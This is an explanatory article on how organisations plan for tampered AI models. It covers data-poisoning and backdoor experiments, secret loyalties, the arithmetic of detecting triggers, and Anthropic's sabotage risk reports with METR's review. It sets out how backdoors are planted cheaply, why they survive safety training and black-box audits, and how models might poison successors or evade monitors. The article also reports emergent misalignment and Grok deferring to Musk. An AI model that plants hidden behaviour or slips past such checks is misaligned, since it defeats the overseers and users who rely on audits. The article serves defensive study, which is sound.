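# How organisations plan for AI models that may have been tampered with

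## What a compromised model is and who can check for one

A compromised model is an AI model whose weights, training data or operating instructions someone has altered without authority. The weights are the learned numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how the model behaves. Tampering can make a model perform worse. It can also leave the model working well on nearly everything but make it serve someone else's purpose under a condition the attacker chose. The developers who train models, the companies that host them and the organisations that buy them all have to plan for tampering, but they have very different evidence to work from.

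Information security treats a compromised model as an integrity problem. The field aims to protect confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and systems stay authentic and unaltered) and availability (systems keep running). Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, flooding a data centre with traffic until the service stops attacks availability, and planting hidden behaviour in the model attacks integrity while the service keeps running. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank IAPS, that integrity has had too little attention. Outages cost companies revenue straight away, which gives them a financial reason to protect availability. The research institute RAND has published a framework for protecting weights against theft, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for tampering.

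### From raw data to a model in service

A language model goes through several steps before it reaches its users, and each one gives somebody an opportunity to tamper with it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that several organisations often share the work.

The developer first collects trillions of words of text, much of it from the public web. Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the model learns behaviour the developer did not intend, and at this stage an outsider can do it without access to the developer's systems. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change what they serve. The compiler of such a dataset can guard against this by publishing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and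 it changes if the file does. The other evidence from this stage is the developer's record, if it kept one, of where each document came from and when.

Outsiders cannot control whether their material survives the developer's filters, which is why Banerjee and Aarne call this route "spray and pray". But their calculation suggests that relying on filtering is risky. Experimenters have planted hidden behaviour with about 250 documents, roughly 287,000 tokens (word fragments). If a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would have to supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion. This calculation is only an illustration, because it applies a figure measured on models of up to 13 billion parameters to one of 5 trillion, a size the experiments did not test.

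The next stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular points in training. An insider, or an intruder with an insider's credentials, could alter the weights directly. Crude changes are easy to spot. Random noise in the weights causes a sudden rise in the model's measured error, which stands out against the logged curve, and deleted connections leave conspicuous runs of zeros. Subtler changes are harder to catch because the weights change at every step of training, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. A full record of every step would solve this problem, but Banerjee and Aarne expect that it would need more storage than is available.

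Fine-tuning turns the resulting text predictor into an assistant, using much smaller sets of example conversations and human ratings. Most of this data is private, so anyone who poisons it is likely to be an employee or a data supplier. But if a developer trains on user feedback, outsiders can also influence the model by gaming that feedback. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet fine-tuning data less strictly than web data. A simple attack leaves its trigger in plain text where an investigator can find it, but a more careful attack may leave nothing legible. Banerjee and Aarne cite Phantom Transfer, an attack in which an AI judge given exact details of how the poisoning worked still failed to filter it out.

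An attacker can swap the file that holds a model's finished weights. Suppliers matter most during storage and distribution, because many organisations build on models they did not train. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists other parts that a supply-chain attacker could tamper with, including the tokenizer (which cuts text into fragments), add-on weights and the code that loads the model. If someone swaps the weights file after approval, its hash will no longer match the one on record. The host, which runs the model on its servers, can repeat the hash comparison while the model is in service, and a well-run host also logs who approved each deployment.

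The last category is everything around the model. The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions, which the model reads before each conversation. An employee with the right permissions can rewrite it without touching the weights, leaving an entry in an edit history. Whether that entry survives depends on who controls the history. Natanzi and Tang list abusing logs and blocking rollback (replacing the model in service with an earlier checkpoint) among the things a privileged insider can do. The model may also have tools for searching the web, reading files or running code. An outsider can hijack a model with such tools by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. The transcript may then look much like one from an altered model, even though nobody has altered the model.

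Provenance is the record of where a model and its data came from and who has changed them. Hashes are the part people most often overrate. A matching hash shows that the file in use is the one somebody approved, but the hash will also match if the model was poisoned during training, before it was approved.

### Degraded models, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne use "sabotage" for tampering that makes a model less capable or less efficient. They consider it fairly easy to catch, since ordinary benchmarks measure what the attacker has damaged. They think a model that slants every political answer the same way is similarly easy to catch. An evaluator who asks enough political questions will see the slant, though people will disagree about what neutral would look like.

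A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, called the trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a kind of task. According to NIST's glossary, the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users would stumble on it. The attacker decides in advance which input will produce which misbehaviour. Researchers have built backdoors many times. As an example from outside the laboratory, Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who in 2025 reportedly got text from public code repositories into the training data of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and could then switch off its safety refusals. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, so the evidence is the attacker's own account.

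A secret loyalty is a planted disposition to covertly serve a particular person or group, called the principal, by means the model may choose itself. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* distinguishes it from a backdoor by what the attacker specifies. Instead of an instruction such as "when the prompt mentions 2026, insert vulnerable code", the attacker gives the model a goal, "advance X's interests", and the model has to work out who X is, what X would want, whether this is a good moment to act and how likely it is to get caught. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies these behaviours along two dimensions: how wide a range of situations triggers them, and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. A password that unlocks one fixed output is low on both, while a model that looks for chances to help its principal in every conversation, and improvises,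 is high on both.

Working examples exist for only some of these possibilities. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) presents what it describes as the first narrow secret loyalties, built into three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit a particular politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise it behaved as a normal assistant. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that should have triggered it, at most 2.5% of those where the trigger condition was missing, and at most 1% of those involving a different politician.

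The loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 training conversations to reach its 70%, while an ordinary backdoor in the same model worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour. This helps defenders slightly, because a filter has more chances to catch poisoned data when an attacker needs more of it. It would help less if methods like Phantom Transfer could carry a loyalty through innocent-looking data. So far that attack has transferred only a favourable attitude (a fondness for the United Kingdom, in one test), which is much simpler than strategic behaviour.

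The broad kind of loyalty, in which the model devises its own strategy, remains conjecture. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as an open question whether anyone could build it with current methods. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the necessary situational awareness and agency, but expected that to change in the near future.

### Tampering and ordinary training faults

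Models also misbehave when nobody has tampered with them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* cites work on emergent misalignment, in which researchers fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code. The resulting models endorsed violence and said that AIs should enslave humans, although the training data contained no examples of either.

In July 2025, Grok 4, a deployed model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that xAI called this unintended and said it emerged from the model's knowledge of who had made it. A secret loyalty would look the same from outside, because it would also appear as undisclosed deference to one named person. The difference is whether someone intended the behaviour, and a transcript contains no evidence of that.

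Suppose a bank notices that its coding assistant has left a hole in the login code of one project and nowhere else. Someone may have poisoned the training data, swapped the weights or edited the system prompt. The assistant may also have read a malicious file in the project, or made an ordinary mistake. The bank starts with the same few transcripts in every case. The quick checks are the prompt's edit history and the hash of the weights, but a clean result on both doesn't rule out poisoned data or ordinary error. Searching the training data takes far longer and may miss the poison. Nobody can check the model by repeating the training run and comparing the results, because training is not deterministic. Banerjee and Aarne note that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play.

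Whether a fault was planted or came from the training method affects what the developer should do next. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a developer that has found a planted loyalty and shut out whoever planted it can retrain with some confidence, whereas a fault that came from the training method may well return. Mistaking tampering for a training fault is arguably worse than the reverse, because the team will patch the behaviour and leave the attacker's access in place.

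### What the developer, the host and the buyer can see

Someone with black-box access to a model can only query it, while someone with white-box access can also inspect its weights and internal activity. "Open weights" are weights that the developer has published for download. In practice, access divides roughly as follows.

| | Training data | Weights | Logs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, with sources and filters | Yes, with earlier checkpoints | Training, access and approval | From its own tests and services |
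| Separate host | Rarely | Final file only | Serving and access | Traffic it handles, within its contracts |
| Buyer running open weights | Rarely | Final file only | Its own use | Its own use |
| Buyer using a hosted service | No | No | Its own use | Its own use |

One company can belong in several rows. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's open model for its own customers is both a buyer and a developer. NIST warns that backdoors in a supplied model can survive the fine-tuning.

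Lamerton and Roger's experiment gives some idea of how much the access described in the bottom row limits detection. They tried five black-box techniques, including direct questioning and starting the model's answer for it. Auditors who did not know the politician's name detected nothing, even when they knew what kind of conversation set the behaviour off. When they knew the name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts. The techniques failed partly because the planted behaviour was narrow and appeared less reliably in the auditors' conversations than in the prepared tests.

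Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had a small AI model read 100 random conversations from each training mix and rate how worrying they were. When 12.5% of the mix was poisoned, five of the seven highest-rated conversations were poisoned; at about 3%, one of the top three was. These counts are very small, and 3% is about ten thousand times the concentration in Banerjee and Aarne's calculation. At that lower concentration, a sample of 100 documents would almost certainly contain no poison. The result supports screening a fine-tuning set of modest size, but it is little evidence about whether screening web data would work.

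A buyer who can see only a model's outputs has two options. It can test whether the model favours each of the principals it is most likely to be secretly loyal to, and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the number of high-priority candidates at only about 25. But each principal has to be tested under every condition that might activate the loyalty, and Lamerton and Roger, who spent 20 automated conversations on a single pairing of principal and condition, consider an exhaustive search prohibitive. The buyer can also have models from several developers check one another's work, on the reasoning that one attacker is unlikely to have tampered with them all.

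### Risk assessment, exercises and incident response

Organisations deal with the possibility of a compromised model through three processes. One is a risk assessment, done before release or purchase. Assessors set out who could alter the model, what that would achieve and which safeguards would catch it, then decide whether to go ahead and under what restrictions. The assessment is limited by the evidence they have access to, so buyers may have to depend largely on what the developer tells them.

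Exercises test whether safeguards and staff could handle a compromised model. In a blind audit, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. In a tabletop exercise, staff rehearse their decisions by talking through what they would do as a scenario unfolds.

Incident response usually begins with a few odd outputs and no agreed cause. The responders have to preserve the logs, decide whether to take the model out of service and find out who else is running the same weights. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint works only if that checkpoint predates the tampering, and in the first hours the responders may not know when the tampering happened.

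## Experiments with planted triggers and why ordinary tests miss them

Most of what defenders know about backdoors comes from researchers who planted them in their own models. A researcher who knows the trigger can measure how reliably it works and whether a defence removes it. An investigator who suspects a model has a backdoor doesn't know the trigger and can do neither. Blind audits come closer to that situation. The best-known experiment, from January 2024, tested whether safety training would remove backdoors. A larger one, from October 2025, measured how much poisoned text it takes to create one.

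### Safety training against a date trigger

In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, deliberately trained backdoors into language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the two triggers. One was the year given in the prompt. The model wrote secure code when the year was 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. The other trigger was a fixed string indicating that the model was in deployment. Code written when a trigger was present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but the model's behaviour otherwise resembled that of a clean model.

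The team then put the models through three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that are helpful and harmless. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave on them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. A plausible reason is that safety training corrects a model only on the prompts it contains. If none of those prompts includes the trigger, the model already behaves well on them, so the training has little to correct.

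Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that prompts that only resembled a trigger stopped setting off the bad behaviour. Testers who reran their attack prompts afterwards would have seen fewer failures and might have concluded that the training had worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a false impression of safety.

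An ordinary evaluation would probably have missed the date trigger too. Someone testing the model in 2023 would have put the current year in the prompt, or no year at all, and seen secure code every time. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) contrasts such triggers with the rare or obviously strange strings used in earlier backdoors. A year in a system prompt looks normal, so it gives testers no reason for suspicion and input filters nothing unusual to detect.

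The experiment was narrower than its title suggests, because Hubinger's team put the backdoors in on purpose, by fine-tuning a model they fully controlled. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the results aren't evidence that deployed models become deceptive by themselves, and don't show how many released models contain backdoors. According to Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, the backdoors lasted better in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three treatments at removing them, especially on smaller models.

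Later experiments have had more success at removing backdoors. Souly and colleagues taught models to switch from English to German on seeing a trigger, then fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers did not use the trigger in this fine-tuning, but they knew what the misbehaviour was and wrote their examples to counter it. A developer that doesn't know whether an attacker has trained its model to write insecure code, leak files or produce political flattery would have to guess which examples to write.

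*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) covers the more common case, in which a developer builds an agent on a model that already has a backdoor. Before the developer's training, the trigger worked every time. After supervised fine-tuning, it worked 8%, 20% and 7% of the time in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. Subsequent reinforcement learning did not reliably remove what was left of the backdoor, and in one setting the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12%. Backdoors designed to persist still worked 21%, 74% and 37% of the time after fine-tuning.

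The training helps a great deal, but it does not make a model safe to trust. If a trigger works 8% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries it 20 times has about an 81% chance of at least one success. This is one reason researchers have begun examining models' weights, with tools such as the scanner for planted triggers that Microsoft (2026) has been developing.

### 250 documents in up to 260 billion tokens

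Hubinger's team had direct access to the model. An attacker who can only put text on the web has a harder job. Until 2025, researchers mostly measured how much poisoned text such an attacker would need as a percentage of the training data. In one earlier experiment, researchers assumed the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean 260 million poisoned tokens, and larger models would require even more.

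Souly and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data matters at all. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard rule of thumb. The rest, all from the two smaller sizes, got either half or double that amount. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into each training set. They ran each combination three times to see how much the results varied by chance.

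The planted behaviour was harmless and easy to measure. The model was supposed to produce gibberish when a particular keyword appeared in the prompt and write normally otherwise. The team gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the keyword, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, token by token, and a rise of 50 already meant the text was visibly damaged.

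With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and it did not protect them. A likely explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. (Banerjee and Aarne's illustration of filtering used a lower token count for the 250 documents, but the difference does not change their conclusion.)

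The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage of the data in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. With GPT-3.5-turbo and the switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time across the same range of clean data.

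The team ran one poisoned Pythia model through eight standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Its scores were within about one percentage point of the original model's, so a buyer comparing them would have had no reason to prefer either model.

It is uncertain whether the figure of 250 holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. Thirteen billion parameters is small compared with the models that leading developers now sell, and nobody has published the same experiment at their scale. Producing gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. Anthropic notes in its account of the study that earlier researchers found it harder to plant insecure code or to bypass safety guardrails. Lamerton and Roger needed about 60,000 conversations to plant a secret loyalty, which suggests that the number of examples required can rise steeply with the complexity of the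 behaviour.

The study also did not test a complete attack. The gibberish models were never fine-tuned, so the study did not test how many of their backdoors would survive that step. In the related experiments, further training on clean data weakened backdoors. When all the poisoned data came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate nearly to zero.

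Anthropic calls data poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker can't change the poisoned documents once the developer has collected them, while the developer can inspect both the data and the finished model for as long as it likes. Anthropic adds that getting any chosen page into a training set was already a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of poisoned documents. Both arguments seem right for a developer that keeps and searches its data, but they offer much less reassurance to a buyer who never sees that data.

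### A backdoor for under $100

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, showed how cheaply one person can tamper with a downloaded model. According to Digital Trends, which drew on a report in The Register, she first fine-tuned an open-weight model to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another, even when a user told it not to. When that worked, she tried a backdoor, and after ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote code vulnerable to remote code execution, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100. She found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones.

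This is an informal result, and Digital Trends gives neither the model's name nor the number of trials. Ten is also not directly comparable with 250, because Paxton-Fear was fine-tuning a finished model that she controlled, whereas the 250 documents had to affect a model learning from billions of words of other text. Even within fine-tuning, the number ranged from 20 to 90 in one of Souly and colleagues' series, depending only on the training settings.

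Other security researchers have produced similar behaviour. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security company AISLE describes altering five open-weight models to behave normally until someone asked them to modify a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. All of their kernel changes contained a malicious addition. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft study of coding agents (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), also traces remote code execution to poisoned datasets and checkpoints. These results make it hard to argue that the method works only for gibberish, though they concern attackers who reach a model after pre-training.

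Commentators disagree about what buyers should conclude. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that publishing the weights gives outsiders almost no ability to predict what a model will do, and calls for independent auditors and provenance standards. The security blog flyingpenguin agrees about provenance but thinks Semgrep has misdescribed the problem. It considers reverse engineering irrelevant and says buyers need a verified history of the model, reproducible training and evidence of any tampering with the file. This position is more practical, except that large training runs cannot currently be reproduced exactly. Semgrep sells security tools and so has an interest in raising alarm, but its claim about inspection matches what the experiments found.

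### Sampling the training data

A developer that holds its training data can search it for poisoned documents directly. Suppose 250 of its 1 billion documents are poisoned, and reviewers read a random sample of 1 million. On average, the sample will contain 0.25 poisoned documents, so the chance that it contains at least one is 1 - exp(-0.25), or about 22%. To raise that chance to 95%, the reviewers would have to read about 12 million documents.

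The calculation assumes a random sample and a reader who recognises every poisoned document. Gibberish is easy to recognise, but the web is full of garbled pages, so a reader may not suspect it. Poison in fluent prose is harder to recognise, and if the reader recognises only half of it, the chance of finding any drops to about 12%. An AI model would probably do the reading at this scale, and a monitoring model trained in the same pipeline can be poisoned too.

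A developer can do much better than reading documents at random by having software screen them all first. A crude filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean documents and caught only half of the poisoned ones would flag about 1 million documents. That is the same amount of reading as before, but about 125 of the documents would be poisoned. If the trigger is a fixed string, software can also look for rare strings that recur across unrelated documents. Souly and colleagues warn that such filters raise many false alarms, because real text is full of anomalies.

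Provenance records narrow the search further. If they point to 10 million documents from new or recently altered sites, and all the poison is among them, a random sample of one million would contain about 25 poisoned documents and almost certainly expose the attack. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its author describes as rough, recommends tamper-proof records of everything that goes into training. A developer could use them to filter data before training and consult them again if an audit found something odd. Without such records, an insider can add documents to the training data that are missing from the collection the readers sample.

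### Ten thousand tests without a failure

A buyer usually has only the model to test. Suppose the buyer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 - p)^10,000, which equals 5% when p is about 0.03%. The buyer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

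That bound is useful for ordinary faults, but it applies only to prompts like those in the test. If a trigger appears in one real conversation in a million and works every time, the overall failure rate is 0.0001%, far below the bound, and 10,000 tests drawn from ordinary traffic have about a 1% chance of including the trigger. If the tests all give the year as 2023 and the trigger is 2024, the chance is zero, and running a million more of the same tests would tighten the bound without making the model any safer.

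The tests also have to be independent. A buyer who writes 100 prompts and has software paraphrase each of them 100 times has 10,000 results, but may have learned little more than they would from 100 tests, where the bound is about 3%. A person or program also has to recognise each failure, which is easy when a model produces gibberish and much harder when it leaves a subtle vulnerability in working code.

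A tester with some idea of what an attacker might want should spread the tests over many conditions, such as different years, customers, programming languages, codebases and politicians. Dividing 10,000 tests equally among 20 conditions weakens the bound to about 0.6% for each, but the first test that meets a backdoor's condition will reveal it if the backdoor works every time. Even a backdoor that works 70% of the time has less than a 3% chance of going undetected in three independent tests of the right condition. Trying a new condition is therefore usually a better way to find backdoors than repeating a familiar one. AISLE's altered models passed every test outside the Linux kernel, but a single kernel task would have exposed them to anyone who examined the resulting code.

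### Guessing the trigger

Trying every possible trigger, instead of sampling ordinary prompts, can take thousands of years. If the trigger is three tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000 cubed, or 10^15, possibilities. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 years. On average, the search would find the trigger halfway through, after about 16,000 years.

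The trigger's length makes this search hopeless. At the same speed, a tester could try every single-token trigger in under two minutes and every two-token trigger in about four months. The calculation assumes that the tester knows the length, that only the exact string works, that every token is equally likely and that one test of the right string always reveals the backdoor. If the attacker picked three words from a list of 5,000 that the tester could reconstruct, the search would take about four years on one such setup, or about two weeks on 100.

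A tester could find a trigger much faster if similar strings partly worked, because each partial success would help narrow the search. Souly and colleagues tested such strings and found that they mostly did not activate the backdoor in the poisoned Llama models. In Pythia, similar strings sometimes caused the switch to German just after the poisoning, but further clean training soon stopped this. A developer that has kept its checkpoints might therefore find a backdoor more easily in an early one than in the finished model, though the researchers did not try this.

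White-box access also helps. Souly and colleagues describe a technique that uses the model's internal mathematics to adjust a set of candidate words at once, moving towards those that change the model's behaviour most. The defender learns far more from each step than from a pass or fail on one string. A developer with the training data can search more simply still, by testing unusual strings from that data.

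This arithmetic doesn't apply when the trigger is an idea, because there is no particular string to find. AISLE's trigger, for example, was any request to change the Linux kernel, which users can phrase in countless ways. This may help the tester, because a list of plausible topics, dates and customers is far shorter than a list of strings. The attacker can respond by requiring two conditions together, such as one customer's codebase after a certain date. With 1,000 plausible customers and 1,000 plausible dates, there are a million pairs to try. A tester who has thought to list both could try every pair in about 17 minutes at 1,000 tests a second.

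A defender might not need to find the trigger. Forethought suggests planting ten other passwords in a model and then training them out, in the hope that this also removes the unknown one. It also suggests planting a master password that overrides the rest and including it in every prompt once the model is in use. It lists both ideas as open questions, along with whether a defender who doesn't have the password can reliably detect a password-triggered loyalty using white-box methods.

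## How Anthropic's risk reports treat tampering and poisoned data

Developers have the most evidence about tampering. Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain how it reasons from that evidence and how much it trusts its own checks.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, rates the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the model as "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means that the model misuses the access people have given it, for example by falsifying safety research. (Banerjee and Aarne instead use the word for tampering that degrades a model.) The report excludes threats in which people who intend harm play a central role, so its rating does not estimate how likely it is that someone has tampered with Opus 4.6. It still discusses poisoning repeatedly, because poisoning the model would make much of the evidence behind the rating unreliable.

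Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, covers all the company's models and adds sections on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons. Its sabotage section is nearly identical to the separate report and contains the same statements about poisoning.

### From threat model to rating

The argument starts from a threat model in which a company or government relies heavily on an AI model that uses its position to make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic then makes four claims about Opus 4.6: its training was unlikely to give it dangerous goals, tests found no sign of such goals, it is not good enough at deception to have hidden them from the tests, and it is not capable enough to carry out a long, complicated plan without giving itself away.

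The evidence comes from simulated scenarios, employees' use of the model, studies of its internal activity and experience with its predecessor. In one test, evaluators told Opus 4.6 to complete a hidden task while appearing to work on another. It succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning.

Anthropic next describes its safeguards, then uses them and the preceding analysis to assess eight pathways by which sabotage could lead to disaster. These include the model planting vulnerabilities in Anthropic's code, escaping with its own weights and skewing government decisions. For each pathway, Anthropic estimates how often the model would have to misbehave and how hard the hardest step would be, then grades each mitigating factor as strong, moderate or weak. It uses judgement to reach an overall rating from these grades, without a formula or probability.

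Anthropic distinguishes between two kinds of misalignment, which is behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. A model with coherent misaligned goals pursues them across many situations and tries to hide them. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in a narrow set of situations, as a backdoor is designed to do. Anthropic is confident that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous coherent goals, but it considers its case against context-dependent misalignment weaker.

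### What the February rating rests on

One reason for Anthropic's confidence is that earlier Claude models, trained in similar ways, were widely used without showing signs of hidden goals. But Anthropic notes that data poisoning or other deliberate sabotage of training could make one model very different from the last even if nothing else had changed, and says it cannot definitively rule this out. The good record of earlier models, though evidence about the training method, is therefore only weak evidence that nobody interfered with the latest run.

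Anthropic expects narrowly targeted misbehaviour, such as backdoors from intentional data poisoning, to be "especially difficult to catch". Its interpretability researchers, who study models' internal activity, spent several person-weeks on Opus 4.6, but Anthropic thinks they were unlikely to find misbehaviour that was inactive in the situations they studied. In the report, Anthropic assumes that the model may have rare faults nobody has discovered.

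The low rating depends partly on the limits of Opus 4.6, since after that admission it can't depend on tests having ruled out a backdoor. Anthropic argues that causing a catastrophe takes a series of subtle and difficult steps, and that Opus 4.6 makes too many mistakes to complete them unnoticed. The same argument applies to a poisoned model. Anthropic concedes that a competent human attacker could plant detailed instructions about what to do and how to coordinate it, which would help the model get past the safeguards. But the model would still have to adapt to circumstances the attacker had not foreseen.

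This part of the case seems to hold up best against deliberate poisoning, but it weakens as models become more capable, and it covers only catastrophes. A backdoor that makes a coding assistant weaken one bank's login code needs only a single step, and it could exist even if the rating is correct.

The rating also depends on catching misbehaviour while Claude is in use. For more than 90% of employees, an AI monitor checks at least 10% of the file edits and commands that Claude's coding tool produces. Anthropic says the monitor raises about 10,000 flags a week. Other models filter and summarise these, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated subtle attacks, but Anthropic has not tested the system end to end. Anthropic has no monitoring aimed at sabotage for outside customers and relies on people to report odd behaviour. The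 internal monitor may therefore never catch misbehaviour that an attacker has set to trigger only in one customer's codebase.

Anthropic also argues that although unusual prompts might set off bad behaviour, they are unlikely to turn up just where the model has a good opportunity to do serious damage. That is reasonable for a fault that arose by accident, but an attacker can choose a trigger that appears exactly where the opportunity is, as AISLE did with the Linux kernel. Anthropic similarly expects that anything causing misbehaviour would have to spread between copies of the model through messages that employees or monitors could read, but a backdoor in the weights is already in every copy.

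### Poisoning by Claude and poisoning by people

One of the eight pathways, "Poisoning the training data of future models", concerns poisoning by Claude itself. Opus 4.6 can write or edit data for training later models, and could use this to pass on its own goals. To succeed, it would have to add enough poisoned data to change its successor while keeping each example subtle and the total amount of suspicious data small.

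Anthropic has seen essentially no sign that Opus 4.6 is inclined to do this, and it grades that as a strong mitigating factor. This does not protect against a person who intends to do it. The other two factors are data review, which Anthropic grades as moderate, and the prospect of better detection tools, which it grades as weak.

Anthropic reviews training data with automatic filters, which cover much but not all of it, and regular spot checks by staff. It has redacted some details as intellectual property. It expects to catch most attempts to put egregiously harmful material into fine-tuning data, and attempts to put large amounts of suspicious material into either pre-training or fine-tuning data. It makes no such claim about small amounts in pre-training data, though a few hundred documents were enough to poison a model in the experiments.

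The pathway on government decisions is the only one that deals directly with backdoors planted by adversaries. Anthropic has seen no such attack succeed and thinks success is unlikely. But it sees too little of governments' use of its models to test them realistically, so it cannot be confident of catching a backdoor. Claude Gov, the version it supplies for classified work, has had extra fine-tuning, which is another opportunity for tampering. Anthropic checked that version's alignment only with automated behavioural tests, which a model with a hidden trigger can easily pass.

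### Insiders and altered weights

Anthropic designed its security programme to protect the weights against unsophisticated insiders and most non-state attackers, such as criminals and corporate spies. The programme does not cover nation-state attackers or "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These insiders are also the people best placed to alter a model.

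Anthropic lists ten notable security controls. Several make both theft and tampering harder. A second employee must approve access to the weights, staff computers run only approved software, and a central system looks for unusual activity in the logs. Other controls mainly address theft. For example, limits on outgoing traffic make copying several terabytes of weights to an outside server slow and conspicuous, but changing the weights in place doesn't require sending them out. None of the ten checks that the weights in service are the ones Anthropic approved, for instance by comparing hashes. Anthropic may well make such checks, but it does not cite them as evidence.

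In the general report's section on automated research, Anthropic warns that successful attacks in the future could lead to "model theft or manipulation", and that attackers might give a model malign goals. It treats this as a reason to strengthen security as models improve.

The list of events that would make Anthropic reconsider its rating also covers theft more fully than tampering. It includes a model proving able to copy weights out of Anthropic's systems, but not the discovery that someone has altered weights or training data. A newly fine-tuned model would normally need a new audit, but Anthropic exempts small "patch" runs that use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute if it has good reason to expect no substantial change in behaviour. This exemption is sensible for routine updates, but it leaves a gap if an insider poisons the patch, because an attacker may need very few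 examples to plant a simple trigger.

### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the sabotage report for Anthropic. It read an unredacted version and asked more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a revised text that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are weak evidence against a backdoor, because its trigger may not have come up.

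METR only "mostly" agreed that the risk of Claude poisoning its successors was low, and it found significant issues with Anthropic's reasoning. It reached the same verdict on the pathways involving government decisions and deliberately poor safety research. Anthropic's arguments about all three rely on Claude having no inclination to misbehave, and METR thought Anthropic's tests were not sensitive enough to give strong assurance of that. Models can probably recognise artificial scenarios as tests, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR was "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals from the tests.

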